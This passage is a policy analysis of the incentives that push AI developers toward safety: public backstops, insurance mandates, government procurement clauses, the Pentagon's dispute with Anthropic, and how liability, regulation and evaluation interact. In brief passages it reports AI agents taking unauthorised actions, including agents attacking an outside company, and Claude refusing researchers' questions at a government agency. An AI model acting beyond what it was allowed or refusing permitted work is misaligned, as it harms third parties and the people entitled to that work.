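A public backstop commits the government to pay part of a loss that is too large for private insurers. The United States created one for terrorism in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, with total payouts limited to $100bn a year. CSIS proposes preparing a backstop for AI, but would first build a database of AI incidents so that Congress had some idea of the risk it was taking on. Under the proposal, developers would pay the first layer of losses, the industry would pay the second, and the government would pay the layer above that.

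The government backstop can weaken developers' incentive to take precautions even if it never pays a claim. CSIS overlooks this when it says that the backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay. Suppose an accident would do $100bn of harm, has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and the government promises to pay everything above $25bn. A precaution costing $20m a year would halve the chance of the accident. It would save society an average of $50m a year but save the industry only $12.5m, so the industry would not pay for it.

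A developer that owns only $25bn would have made the same choice without the backstop, because it could not lose more than that. The backstop then mainly moves the loss from victims to taxpayers. But it does subsidize risk-taking by a company such as Alphabet, which could pay far more than $25bn and would no longer have to. The government could prevent this by recovering its money from the responsible company after an accident. It could also charge a premium that fell when the company took the precaution, but it would then face the same pricing problem as private insurers.

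AIUC and its co-authors similarly complain that the terrorism programme works in practice as a subsidy. That is partly why CSIS prefers the nuclear arrangement, which puts private and industry money at risk first. Even a generous backstop has a limit, as Weil notes that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no payment could compensate people who died.

### Which developers should have to insure?

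Private insurers could not meet a large mandate today. If each of five frontier developers had to buy $10bn of cover, insurers would have to offer $50bn, far more than current market limits suggest they could. CSIS warns that many businesses cannot carry out activities they cannot insure. A mandate would make this a legal requirement for frontier developers, so insurers who could not price the risk would in effect decide who may develop frontier AI.

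Weil sees no problem if a developer slows down because it cannot afford the premium for a dangerous practice. That view is persuasive when the premium reflects the danger, but less so when an insurer charges more only because a new developer has no track record. The government could require less coverage at first and raise the amount as insurers gained experience. Developers could also meet part of the requirement with their own money, held in a mutual or a protected fund, which would make a large requirement possible before ordinary insurers were ready.

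Start-ups are the hardest case for an insurance mandate. As with small oil producers in Texas, a mandate would probably change their behaviour most but could also drive them out of the market. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold, such as the $500m in Illinois's audit law, would protect competition but would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. A requirement based on what a model can do would cover that company, and a start-up could then avoid the largest premiums by building less dangerous systems or using an insured developer's model. Regulators would need reliable tests of dangerous capabilities, and they would have to run them before the start-up could afford the insurance.

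## Can buyers' contract rules make safety a condition of sale?

Even where the law does not require a developer to carry insurance, a customer can refuse to sign a contract without it. A large buyer can use procurement, the process of choosing suppliers and agreeing terms with them, to demand tests and safeguards that no law requires. Brundage and colleagues want governments to build audits into their purchasing, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want public contracts to require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

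Governments have a reason to ask for more safeguards than private customers do. A bank that buys an AI agent mainly wants to protect its own money and data, but a city also answers to residents who had no say in the purchase, so it may be willing to pay for safeguards that protect third parties.

### How contract terms change a supplier's choices

An entry requirement excludes any bidder that fails it, however low its price. It gives bidders a reason to meet the minimum but not to exceed it. Scoring bids can reward bidders for exceeding the minimum, provided the score measures safety.

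Suppose a city wants an AI agent to process housing applications. Supplier A charges $10m, and its agent takes 2 unauthorised actions per 10,000 test tasks. Supplier B charges $8.8m and has more safety documentation, but its agent takes 40. The cheapest bid gets full marks for price, and the other gets proportionally fewer. If the city scores test results, an agent with no unauthorised actions gets full marks and one with 50 or more gets none.

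| How the city scores safety | A's total out of 100 | B's total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points for documents (A gets 20, B gets 30) | 81.6 | 100 |
| 30 points for test results | 90.4 | 76 |
| 5 points for test results | 88.4 | 96 |

B wins if the city scores documents, and also if it scores test results but gives them too little weight.

Other terms apply after the city signs. If the supplier must report incidents, the city learns about failures it might not notice, and audit rights let it check the supplier's logs. An indemnity can make the supplier pay if a resident sues the city over the agent's mistakes. The right to terminate puts the supplier's future profit at risk, but that may not be enough to get a fault fixed. A supplier that expects another $2m of profit from the contract would rather lose the contract than pay for a $3m repair.

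A clause that merely asks for an independent evaluation lets the supplier choose a lenient evaluator, test an old version and file the report. The city could write this instead:

> Before launch, and within 30 days of any major change to the model, an evaluator the city chooses will test the version residents use on 10,000 tasks the supplier has not seen. The evaluator will send its full findings to the city. The supplier will receive the last 10% of its fee only if the agent takes no more than 10 unauthorised actions. If the agent takes more than 50, the city may suspend it.

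Supplier B would lose $880,000 by failing this test, so it would pay for a $600,000 repair that let its agent pass. If the city held back only 5%, or $440,000, B would not make the repair. In either case, B would earn nothing by writing a better report.

The clause still gives B no reason to reduce dangers that the test doesn't cover. The test also reveals little about rare disasters, because an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of causing one on each task would get through all 10,000 tasks without incident 99% of the time.

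Private buyers can use the same terms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires all financial firms to include audit and termination rights in contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions. This strengthens the firms' position because an AI developer cannot avoid those terms by selling to a less demanding European bank.

### What current purchasing rules ask for

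US federal rules combine safety with several other aims. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 tells agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it and make sure people can intervene. AI is high-impact if it is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the requirements, unless a senior official grants a waiver. M-25-22 covers purchasing, including data rights, dependence on one vendor and, as Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) describes, a preference for American AI.

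A third memo, from December 2025, requires language models to be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools", as quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). Vendors must give agencies enough information to check this, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). Accurate answers can prevent some accidents, but a politically neutral agent could still break into someone else's server.

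The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, put a new contract clause into effect on 19 October 2026. It applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data. The table groups the clause's main duties by purpose and draws on MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

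| Purpose | What the clause provides |
|---|---|
| Safety | Commercially reasonable means for people to oversee the model, intervene and trace its steps. The government may test it for safety, bias and truthfulness, and suspend its use |
| Data and security | Contractors keep government data separate, don't train on it without permission, and report security incidents that may affect it within 72 hours |
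| Accuracy and neutrality | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| National origin | Contractors use American systems as far as possible and disclose changes made for foreign governments |

The duties on data are more specific than those on safety. For example, the 72-hour reporting rule covers only security incidents that may affect government data. If a contractor's agents attacked an outside company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the rule would probably not require a report. The government's right to test is more promising, but it achieves little unless agencies have the staff to use it.

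California's 2024 purchasing guidelines require bidders to disclose generative AI and require state departments to assess its risks before signing a contract. The EU's model clauses, updated in March 2025, address safety in more detail. The version for high-risk systems covers risk management, accuracy, record-keeping, human oversight and the buyer's right to an audit. But public bodies don't have to use it, and it leaves liability and payment to the rest of the contract. British guidance from 2020 advises public bodies to assess an AI system's likely effects before buying it and to avoid dependence on one vendor. A later notice suggests questions about bidders' use of AI. None of these documents makes an independent evaluation of the underlying model a general condition of sale.

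### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

A powerful buyer can also press a developer to remove limits on use. Anthropic signed a $200m contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. The company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

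Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to drop the limits in February 2026, and it refused. On 3 March he designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the military.

The department feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes its evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would break its terms of use. Another argument for the department's position is that, in a democracy, elected officials and the law should decide how the military acts, not a supplier.

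Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that AI made mass surveillance a new kind of threat to liberty. The company also disputed that it was a security risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

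Two courts reached opposite results on much the same facts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the wording of the two laws. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the California judge found "unlawful retaliation".

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
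|---|---|---|
| **Ruling** | For Anthropic, in August 2026 | For the department, by two votes to one, on 25 September 2026 |
| **Whose conduct the law covers** | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| **Why the department acted** | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Effect** | The court permanently blocked one designation | The other designation remains in force |

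The appeals court accepted that the department had skipped a legally required procedure before acting, but called this a harmless error. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, saying the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse thought it would probably agree to the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

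Anthropic has lost its military contracts, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to still treat the ban as active. However, Mondaq notes that they need to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

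The ban probably cost Anthropic much more than the $200m contract because it also affected sales to military contractors. The company estimates its losses in the billions, but no court has confirmed that figure. Anthropic could afford to refuse, and it raised $81.3bn when it listed its shares in November. A start-up that sold mostly to the military might have given in.

The department appears to accept some limits on use. OpenAI says its defence contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' terms may differ in wording or in who decides whether a use is allowed, but outsiders would need to see the full contracts to know.

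The same conflict appeared in civilian purchasing. GSA's draft clause of March 2026 would have licensed the government to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA pulled back from this in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause still overrides supplier policies and terms of service that conflict with it, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer that relies on its terms of service to prevent a dangerous use therefore has to check that they don't conflict with the clause.

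### Evidence from airbags and cybersecurity

In the mid-1980s GSA ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver airbags, at a time when American carmakers offered hardly any cars with them. The order was less than 0.05% of a market of roughly 11 million new cars a year. But it gave Ford a guaranteed customer and both sides experience with airbags in everyday driving. Ford then offered the airbag to ordinary buyers as an option.

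Later regulation, more than the federal order, explains why airbags became widespread. In 1984 the Transportation Department adopted a rule that phased in automatic protection, such as airbags or automatic seat belts, unless enough states passed seat-belt laws. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags, with deadlines later in the decade. The federal order is better evidence that a buyer can help introduce an unfamiliar safety device than that it can spread the device through the whole market.

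The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is a closer parallel to AI certification. It certifies that an organisation has five basic protections against common cyberattacks, including firewalls and prompt software updates. Since October 2014, the central government has required certification for many contracts that involve personal information or certain IT services. For the basic certificate, an outside body reviews the organisation's self-assessment, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds technical tests.

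The British government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. This comparison has a selection problem, because careful firms are more likely to get certified. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 12.5% chance, and only the careful firms apply. The certified firms would make 92% fewer claims even if certification did nothing to reduce claims.

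There is some evidence that the protections themselves work. Researchers at Lancaster University tested them against 200 known software vulnerabilities and found that they would fully or partly prevent attacks using most of those vulnerabilities. This result does not depend on which firms choose to apply for certification, but it does not show how well certified firms maintain the protections after the assessment.

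In a private-sector example, the British wealth manager St James's Place required more than 2,800 partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and reported about 80% fewer security incidents. Careless partners could not opt out, which reduces the selection problem. But there was no comparison group, so other security improvements at the time could explain part of the fall. Researchers could measure the effect of government purchasing more reliably by comparing suppliers whose contracts came under the 2014 rule with similar suppliers whose contracts did not.

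The requirement has not led many businesses in the wider economy to get certified. In recent government surveys, only about 3% of British businesses said they had Cyber Essentials.

### What limits a buyer's power

A buyer can change an industry if it accounts for enough of the industry's sales. Tomei and colleagues use NASA's Apollo programme as their case study of procurement. By a common estimate, Apollo bought about 60% of the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1963, so manufacturers had good reason to meet its demands for reliability. No single agency has a comparable share of the AI market.

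Smaller buyers can act together. Suppose an evaluation costs a developer $50m, and each of ten governments would bring the developer $8m in profit. The developer would refuse a government that demanded the evaluation alone, but would pay for it if seven or more demanded the same one. If each government wrote its own test, the developer might have to pay for several.

**Separate versions.** Suppose a government contract would bring a developer $40m in profit. Adding the required safeguard to its main model would cost $10m and lose it $50m in sales to customers who dislike the safeguard. A special government version would cost $25m. The developer would build the special version and keep $15m, and other customers would continue to use the model without the safeguard. A contract could have a wider effect by covering practices that a developer cannot easily vary by customer, such as how it contains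 agents during training.

A buyer's threat to leave is weak when no other supplier can meet its needs. Poland agreed in November 2026 to pay about $300m over five years for Maven, battlefield software from the American company Palantir. Its defence minister said no European company could offer the same capabilities, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Switching can be slow even when a buyer has alternatives. The US Defense Department had other AI suppliers, but it set a deadline of 30 September to stop using Anthropic's products, almost seven months after the designation.

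Safety rules in contracts can be weakly enforced. From the end of 2017, many American defence contractors had to meet a federal cybersecurity standard, but they mostly assessed themselves. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the contractors it examined had not consistently followed the standard. In November 2025 the department began phasing in required outside assessments for some contracts. The GSA clause could have the same problem. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors can show that they checked their subcontractors by collecting signed statements and existing audit documents.

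**Costs for small firms.** A $200,000 evaluation adds 2% to the cost of a $10m contract but 50% to a $400,000 one. Small companies also often build their products on another company's model. Legal 500 warns that such a contractor may remain responsible for the GSA clause's requirements while depending on the model's developer to report changes and security incidents. A large developer can ignore a small customer's requests, so the contract puts pressure on the company least able to make the model safer. The government could instead get the developer's evaluation once, let every small supplier rely on it, and check only what each supplier had added.

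## How do these mechanisms strengthen or weaken one another?

Two incentives are complements if each makes the other work better, and substitutes if each reduces how much the other adds. Liability and customer demand are partly substitutes, because a customer who expects compensation after an accident has less reason to pay extra for a safer model. Evaluation and insurance are more often complements, because an insurer can charge careful developers less if it trusts their test results.

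### Liability and safety rules

Of these mechanisms, economists have most fully worked out how liability and safety regulation interact. A regulator tells a company in advance how careful to be, while a court makes it pay after harm occurs. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run. Liability lets a company use what it knows about its own product to decide how careful to be. Regulation works even if the company can't pay or nobody can trace the harm, but the regulator may know too little to set the right level of care for each company.

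A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), adds these problems to the care model. Victims sue with probability q, and a firm that could do harm h has assets y, so the firm minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y) instead of x + p(x)h. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across firms and so has to set one standard for all of them.

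In the paper's numerical example, h is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. If the regulator used only a standard, the best one would require every firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows what happens when firms can also be held liable.

| Firm's assets | Chance that victims sue | Better method if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
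| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All of them |

When firms have assets of $80,000, most already spend more than $70 because they fear lawsuits, so the regulator can lower the standard and spare the safest firms some needless expense. When firms have assets of $60,000, liability is too weak to make any of them exceed the standard, so adding it to regulation achieves nothing. An AI developer that could do far more harm than it can pay for resembles the firms in the bottom row. A developer whose agents cause many small, easily traced losses is closer to the firms at the top.

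Shavell also considers a regulator that knows about a danger the firms have underestimated, in which case the best standard is higher. A government that had tested many developers' models might know of such a danger.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, make a different case for using both liability and regulation. In their model, firms can always pay and victims always sue, but a firm cannot be sure how much care a court will require under negligence. We can illustrate the effect by adding a fourth option, light care, to the care model. Light care costs 1 and cuts the chance of the accident from 15% to 13%. The firm thinks there is a 90% chance that a court would require no care, a 5% chance of light care, 3% of moderate care and 2% of high care.

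| Legal minimum | Firm's cost with no care | With light care | With moderate care | With high care | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.65 | 3.2 | 6 | No care |
| Light care | Not allowed | 7.5 | 5 | 6 | Moderate care |
| Moderate care | Not allowed | Not allowed | 7 | 6 | High care |

If the regulator requires light care, the firm knows that no court will accept less. The chances that a court would require light, moderate or high care rise to 50%, 30% and 20%. Moderate care, which is best for society, then becomes the firm's cheapest choice. If the regulator requires moderate care instead, the firm takes too much care because it worries about a stricter court. The best legal minimum is therefore lower than the level of care that is best for society.

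Regulation doesn't always help in this model, because a firm that was already too careful for fear of an unpredictable court would become more careful still. The proof also needs extra assumptions. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in their comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, point out that it uses the average harm from all accidents, when it should use the average from accidents for which a court holds the firm liable. These averages could differ if courts demand more care when the harm turned out to be large. The proof is complete if, for example, firms pay the average harm expected beforehand and the chance of an accident does not depend on what shapes the court's view.

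AI developers face similar uncertainty about how courts will judge them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry some legal weight, because courts ask whether precautions were reasonable, not just whether they were common. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, could therefore count against a developer that ignored it, even though no general law requires developers to follow it. A published standard can thus make liability more predictable without replacing it.

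Liability may also need support because money cannot fully compensate for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient in such cases, at least where potential victims can affect their own exposure to the danger, and that adding a safety rule may be best. A tax on risky activity could also supplement liability. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, concludes that liability should be used as much as possible, with a tax covering only the harm for which nobody sues. The state must estimate the expected harm before setting a tax, whereas a court can wait to see how much harm occurs.

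### Adding liability and insurance to the earlier example

In the example that opened the discussion of incentives, an independent evaluation and its fixes cost $25m and cut the yearly chance of a $5bn accident from 2% to 1%. Customers would suffer $1bn of the harm, so they would pay at most $10m for the lower risk.

Now suppose the developer is strictly liable and has $1.5bn of assets. The evaluation reduces the chance of losing them by one percentage point, which is worth $15m to the developer. After an accident, victims would recover only 30% of their losses, leaving customers with $700m in uncompensated losses. Customers would therefore pay $7m for the same one-point reduction in risk. The total is $22m, which is still less than the evaluation costs, so the developer still declines it.

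A law then requires the developer to insure the full $5bn. The evaluation cuts expected claims by $50m a year, and if the premium fell by the same amount, the developer would pay for the evaluation. But the premium might reflect only 30% of the improvement, saving the developer $15m, because the insurer does not trust the evaluator. Customers would not pay extra for the evaluation, because the insurance would fully compensate them. The developer therefore has less incentive to pay for the evaluation than it had before insurance became compulsory.

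A more reliable evaluation could raise the share reflected in the premium to 80%, which would make it worth $40m to the developer. The table assumes that customers, like the insurer, respond only to an evaluation they trust.

| | Value to the developer of an evaluation that outsiders doubt | Value of an evaluation that outsiders trust |
|---|---|---|
| Liability without insurance | $15m | $22m |
| Liability with full insurance | $15m | $40m |

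Trust in the evaluation adds $7m without insurance and $25m with it. Insurance adds $18m if outsiders trust the evaluation and nothing if they doubt it. Each adds more here when the other is present, and the developer spends the $25m only when it has both.

Competition can still undo this. If the evaluation delays a release and the developer loses $40m in profits on sales that go to rivals, the total cost rises to $65m and the developer again declines to run it. If every rival had to wait just as long, the developer would not lose those sales and the cost would return to $25m. That would require a rule that binds the rivals, because in Gan's model they only partly match one lab's slowdown. He expects the audits in the White House accord to reduce risk only if they lead to more safety work, because they would not change how much each developer gains from speeding up.

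The example assumes that the developer cares only about its average profit, that every victim sues and wins, and that victims share whatever money is available in proportion to their losses. Several changes would reverse the result:

- A developer with more than about $1.9bn of assets would buy a trusted evaluation without any insurance.
- If victims recovered only 40% of their losses, the fully insured developer would save $16m on its premium and customers would add $6m, so it would decline.
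- Under negligence, if courts treated the evaluation as part of reasonable care, the developer would remove all of its liability by running it. That would save $30m even without insurance.

Limited assets also make care slightly cheaper, as Trout notes, because a company that goes bankrupt after an accident would have lost the money even if it hadn't spent it on care. The saving in this example is only about $250,000 a year, because there is a 1% chance that the $25m would otherwise have gone to victims.

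### A disaster a hundred times larger

The same evaluation might instead cut the yearly chance of a $500bn disaster from 0.02% to 0.01%, which would still be worth $50m a year to society. Suppose the developer has $150bn of assets and $5bn of insurance, and customers again bear a fifth of the harm.

| Who gains | Value of the evaluation per year |
|---|---|
| The developer, which is less likely to lose its assets | $15m |
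| The insurer, which is less likely to pay out its $5bn | $0.5m |
| Customers, who would recover only 31% of their losses | About $7m |
| Total | About $22.4m |

The developer declines even if the insurer passes on its entire saving. Better evidence raises the share of the improvement reflected in the premium from 30% to 80%, but this is worth only $250,000, compared with $25m for the smaller accident. Evaluation and insurance still complement each other, but the insurance covers only 1% of the harm. The $7m from customers is also optimistic for a chance as small as 0.02%.

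A developer would buy the evaluation if it could pay victims about $190bn in total, so one of the richest technology companies might buy it, but a start-up would not. Poorer developers would also buy it if they were fully insured, but no market could insure one company for $500bn.

A legal requirement to run the evaluation would work even if the developer's assets could not cover the harm, which is when Shavell's model favours regulation. But the regulator would have to know that the evaluation halves the danger. If the evaluation cut the chance of harm only from 0.02% to 0.018%, it would prevent $10m of expected harm a year, and the requirement would cost $15m a year more than it saved. For dangers this large, public research into which tests work could be worth more than another private incentive.

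### Combinations that do harm

A lenient auditor's certificate is worth little to a developer if it only impresses a few customers, but it is worth much more if a safe harbour means it also protects the developer from lawsuits. In the $5bn example, a developer with $1.5bn of assets and no insurance expects to lose $30m a year through liability, so it would pay up to that much for protection.

The safe harbour would work if every auditor insisted on the $25m evaluation and its fixes. The developer would then spend $25m to save $30m, although liability alone had not persuaded it to do so. But if one auditor would approve the existing model for $1m, the developer would choose that auditor and save a net $29m. Victims would lose their compensation, and an insurer would have no reason to inspect a developer that nobody could sue.

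Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against using tort liability to make developers bear the costs they impose on others, but accepts that any sound system must make them do so to some meaningful extent. A safe harbour with lenient auditors would not do this. Brundage and colleagues propose narrower safe harbours that would protect good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established good practice, and would avoid leaving a gap in liability. They also want a body that would inspect auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

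Liability insurance can weaken safety testing by giving insurers a reason to hide incident data. Suppose an AI agent causes $20m of damage, and a full technical report would raise the victims' chance of proving negligence from 30% to 60%. Releasing the report would cost the insurer an extra $6m on average. It would prevent $15m of harm if evaluators could use it to find the same fault elsewhere, but other insurers would cover most of those losses. An insurer that considers only its own claims would suppress the report. Evaluators would then keep using tests that miss the fault, and buyers would keep trusting the results.

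Strict liability would remove this conflict. An insurer that covered the whole industry might also release the report, since it would gain most of the $15m. Another remedy is to share incident data through a body that includes the government. Trout points to the financial industry's organisation for sharing cyber threat information.

Procurement can lock in an outdated test. A government that writes a particular test into a five-year contract gives the developer a reason to keep passing it, even after the model has changed so much that the test reveals little. The damage can spread if an insurer accepts the same test as a condition of cover, or a court takes it as evidence of reasonable care. A developer that has found a better test would then have to pay for both, while a rival that used only the old one could win the same contracts.

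Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every audit to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Auditors could periodically review things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and do another check after a new release or a serious incident. A purchasing contract could require a current audit of this kind instead of naming a specific test. Such a contract gives evaluators more discretion, so it works best when the buyer chooses the evaluator.

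### Is it better to have several sources of demand?

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage argues for several independent "demand signals" instead of one. Governments, companies and investors could all ask for proof of safety before they buy or invest, and insurers could offer lower premiums to those who provide it, though he is not sure that cyber insurance was a success. He most favors federal fines for breaking specified safety standards, combined with encouragement to report mistakes honestly. But he thinks that several sources of demand would be harder for the industry to capture, and that some would still work if others failed.

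The $5bn example supports part of his case. Without insurance, liability was worth $15m to the developer and customer demand was worth $7m. A government contract that required the evaluation and added $4m of profit a year would take the total above $25m, although none of the three would be enough alone. The strength of these incentives can also vary between developers. A company rich enough to ignore its insurance premium might still want a defence contract.

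Demand for safety testing from several buyers is less useful if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose an insurer, an investor and a government each commission an evaluation that misses a serious fault 20% of the time. If the evaluations' errors are independent, all three miss the fault 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% if the buyers share one report. Separate evaluations cost more, though, and developers would have trouble meeting three conflicting standards. Brundage wants standards to overlap in some ways and differ in others, so that one can set a minimum while another encourages improvement. Buyers could share one thorough evaluation and spend a little more to have it checked independently.

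Evidence of developers' safety work can also make a race between them less dangerous. Brundage thinks developers who suspect one another of exaggerating their safety work may cut corners themselves, and that this is already happening. Reliable evaluations could reassure them, but only if they can see enough of each other's results to believe them.

Developers may not act on evaluations even when there is demand for them. Miranda Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology and previously worked on responsible AI at Meta, said in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that she cited the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation.

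Splitting the $25m into $5m for the evaluation and $20m for the fixes illustrates her point. If a law required only the evaluation, the developer would spend the $5m but leave the faults alone, because the $20m in fixes would save it only $15m in liability. If the law also required the developer to publish the findings, customers would add $7m to the benefit of the fixes, raising it to $22m, and the developer would make them. For some faults, the additional tool can therefore be as modest as a publication requirement. For a fault that threatens only people who aren't customers and would cost more to fix than the developer would save in liability, the government would need the power to order the repair.

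Outside testing may also concentrate on the wrong harms. According to Broadband Breakfast, a September paper Bogen co-wrote warned that industry proposals mostly address catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights and liberties. It also warned about "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors. If insurers and government buyers also adopted those proposals, their requirements would have the same gaps and could make it even harder for new companies to enter the market.

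### Do private schemes displace public rules?

A government that relies on private evaluators and insurers may never build the expertise to regulate AI itself. Trout calls this concern "very warranted" and cites Anton Leicht's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* (2025) for it. Private firms might hire the few people who can test frontier models, and legislators might put off public rules because someone already seems to be checking. The government would then be poorly prepared if the private scheme failed.

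Trout replies that private schemes sometimes strengthen public ones. The threat of government action can make an industry take its own rules more seriously. Insurers can also try out a safety measure and then lobby for a law requiring it, as they did with airbags. He gives these as examples, not as evidence of what usually happens, and says a full analysis would need a separate paper.

The airbag example may not apply well to AI. The airbag law imposed costs on carmakers, while the insurers' customers were drivers. An AI insurer's customers could be the developers themselves, and in a mutual the developers would own the insurer. The insurer would then have less reason to lobby for expensive rules on developers, especially if those rules also made developers easier to sue.

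Some displacement of regulation is desirable if the private incentives work. In the models of Shavell and of Kolstad and colleagues, the regulator sets a lower standard because liability will make firms do more than it requires. This becomes dangerous if lawmakers set a low standard and then weaken liability, or if they rely on liability for disasters that no developer could pay for. A government that relies partly on private schemes to reduce risk therefore needs to check that they still do so.

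California offers some evidence that voluntary schemes don't displace compulsory testing. State officials proposed compulsory testing only two months after the governor signed the voluntary scheme for private evaluators, though the breaches that summer may have pushed the state to act anyway.
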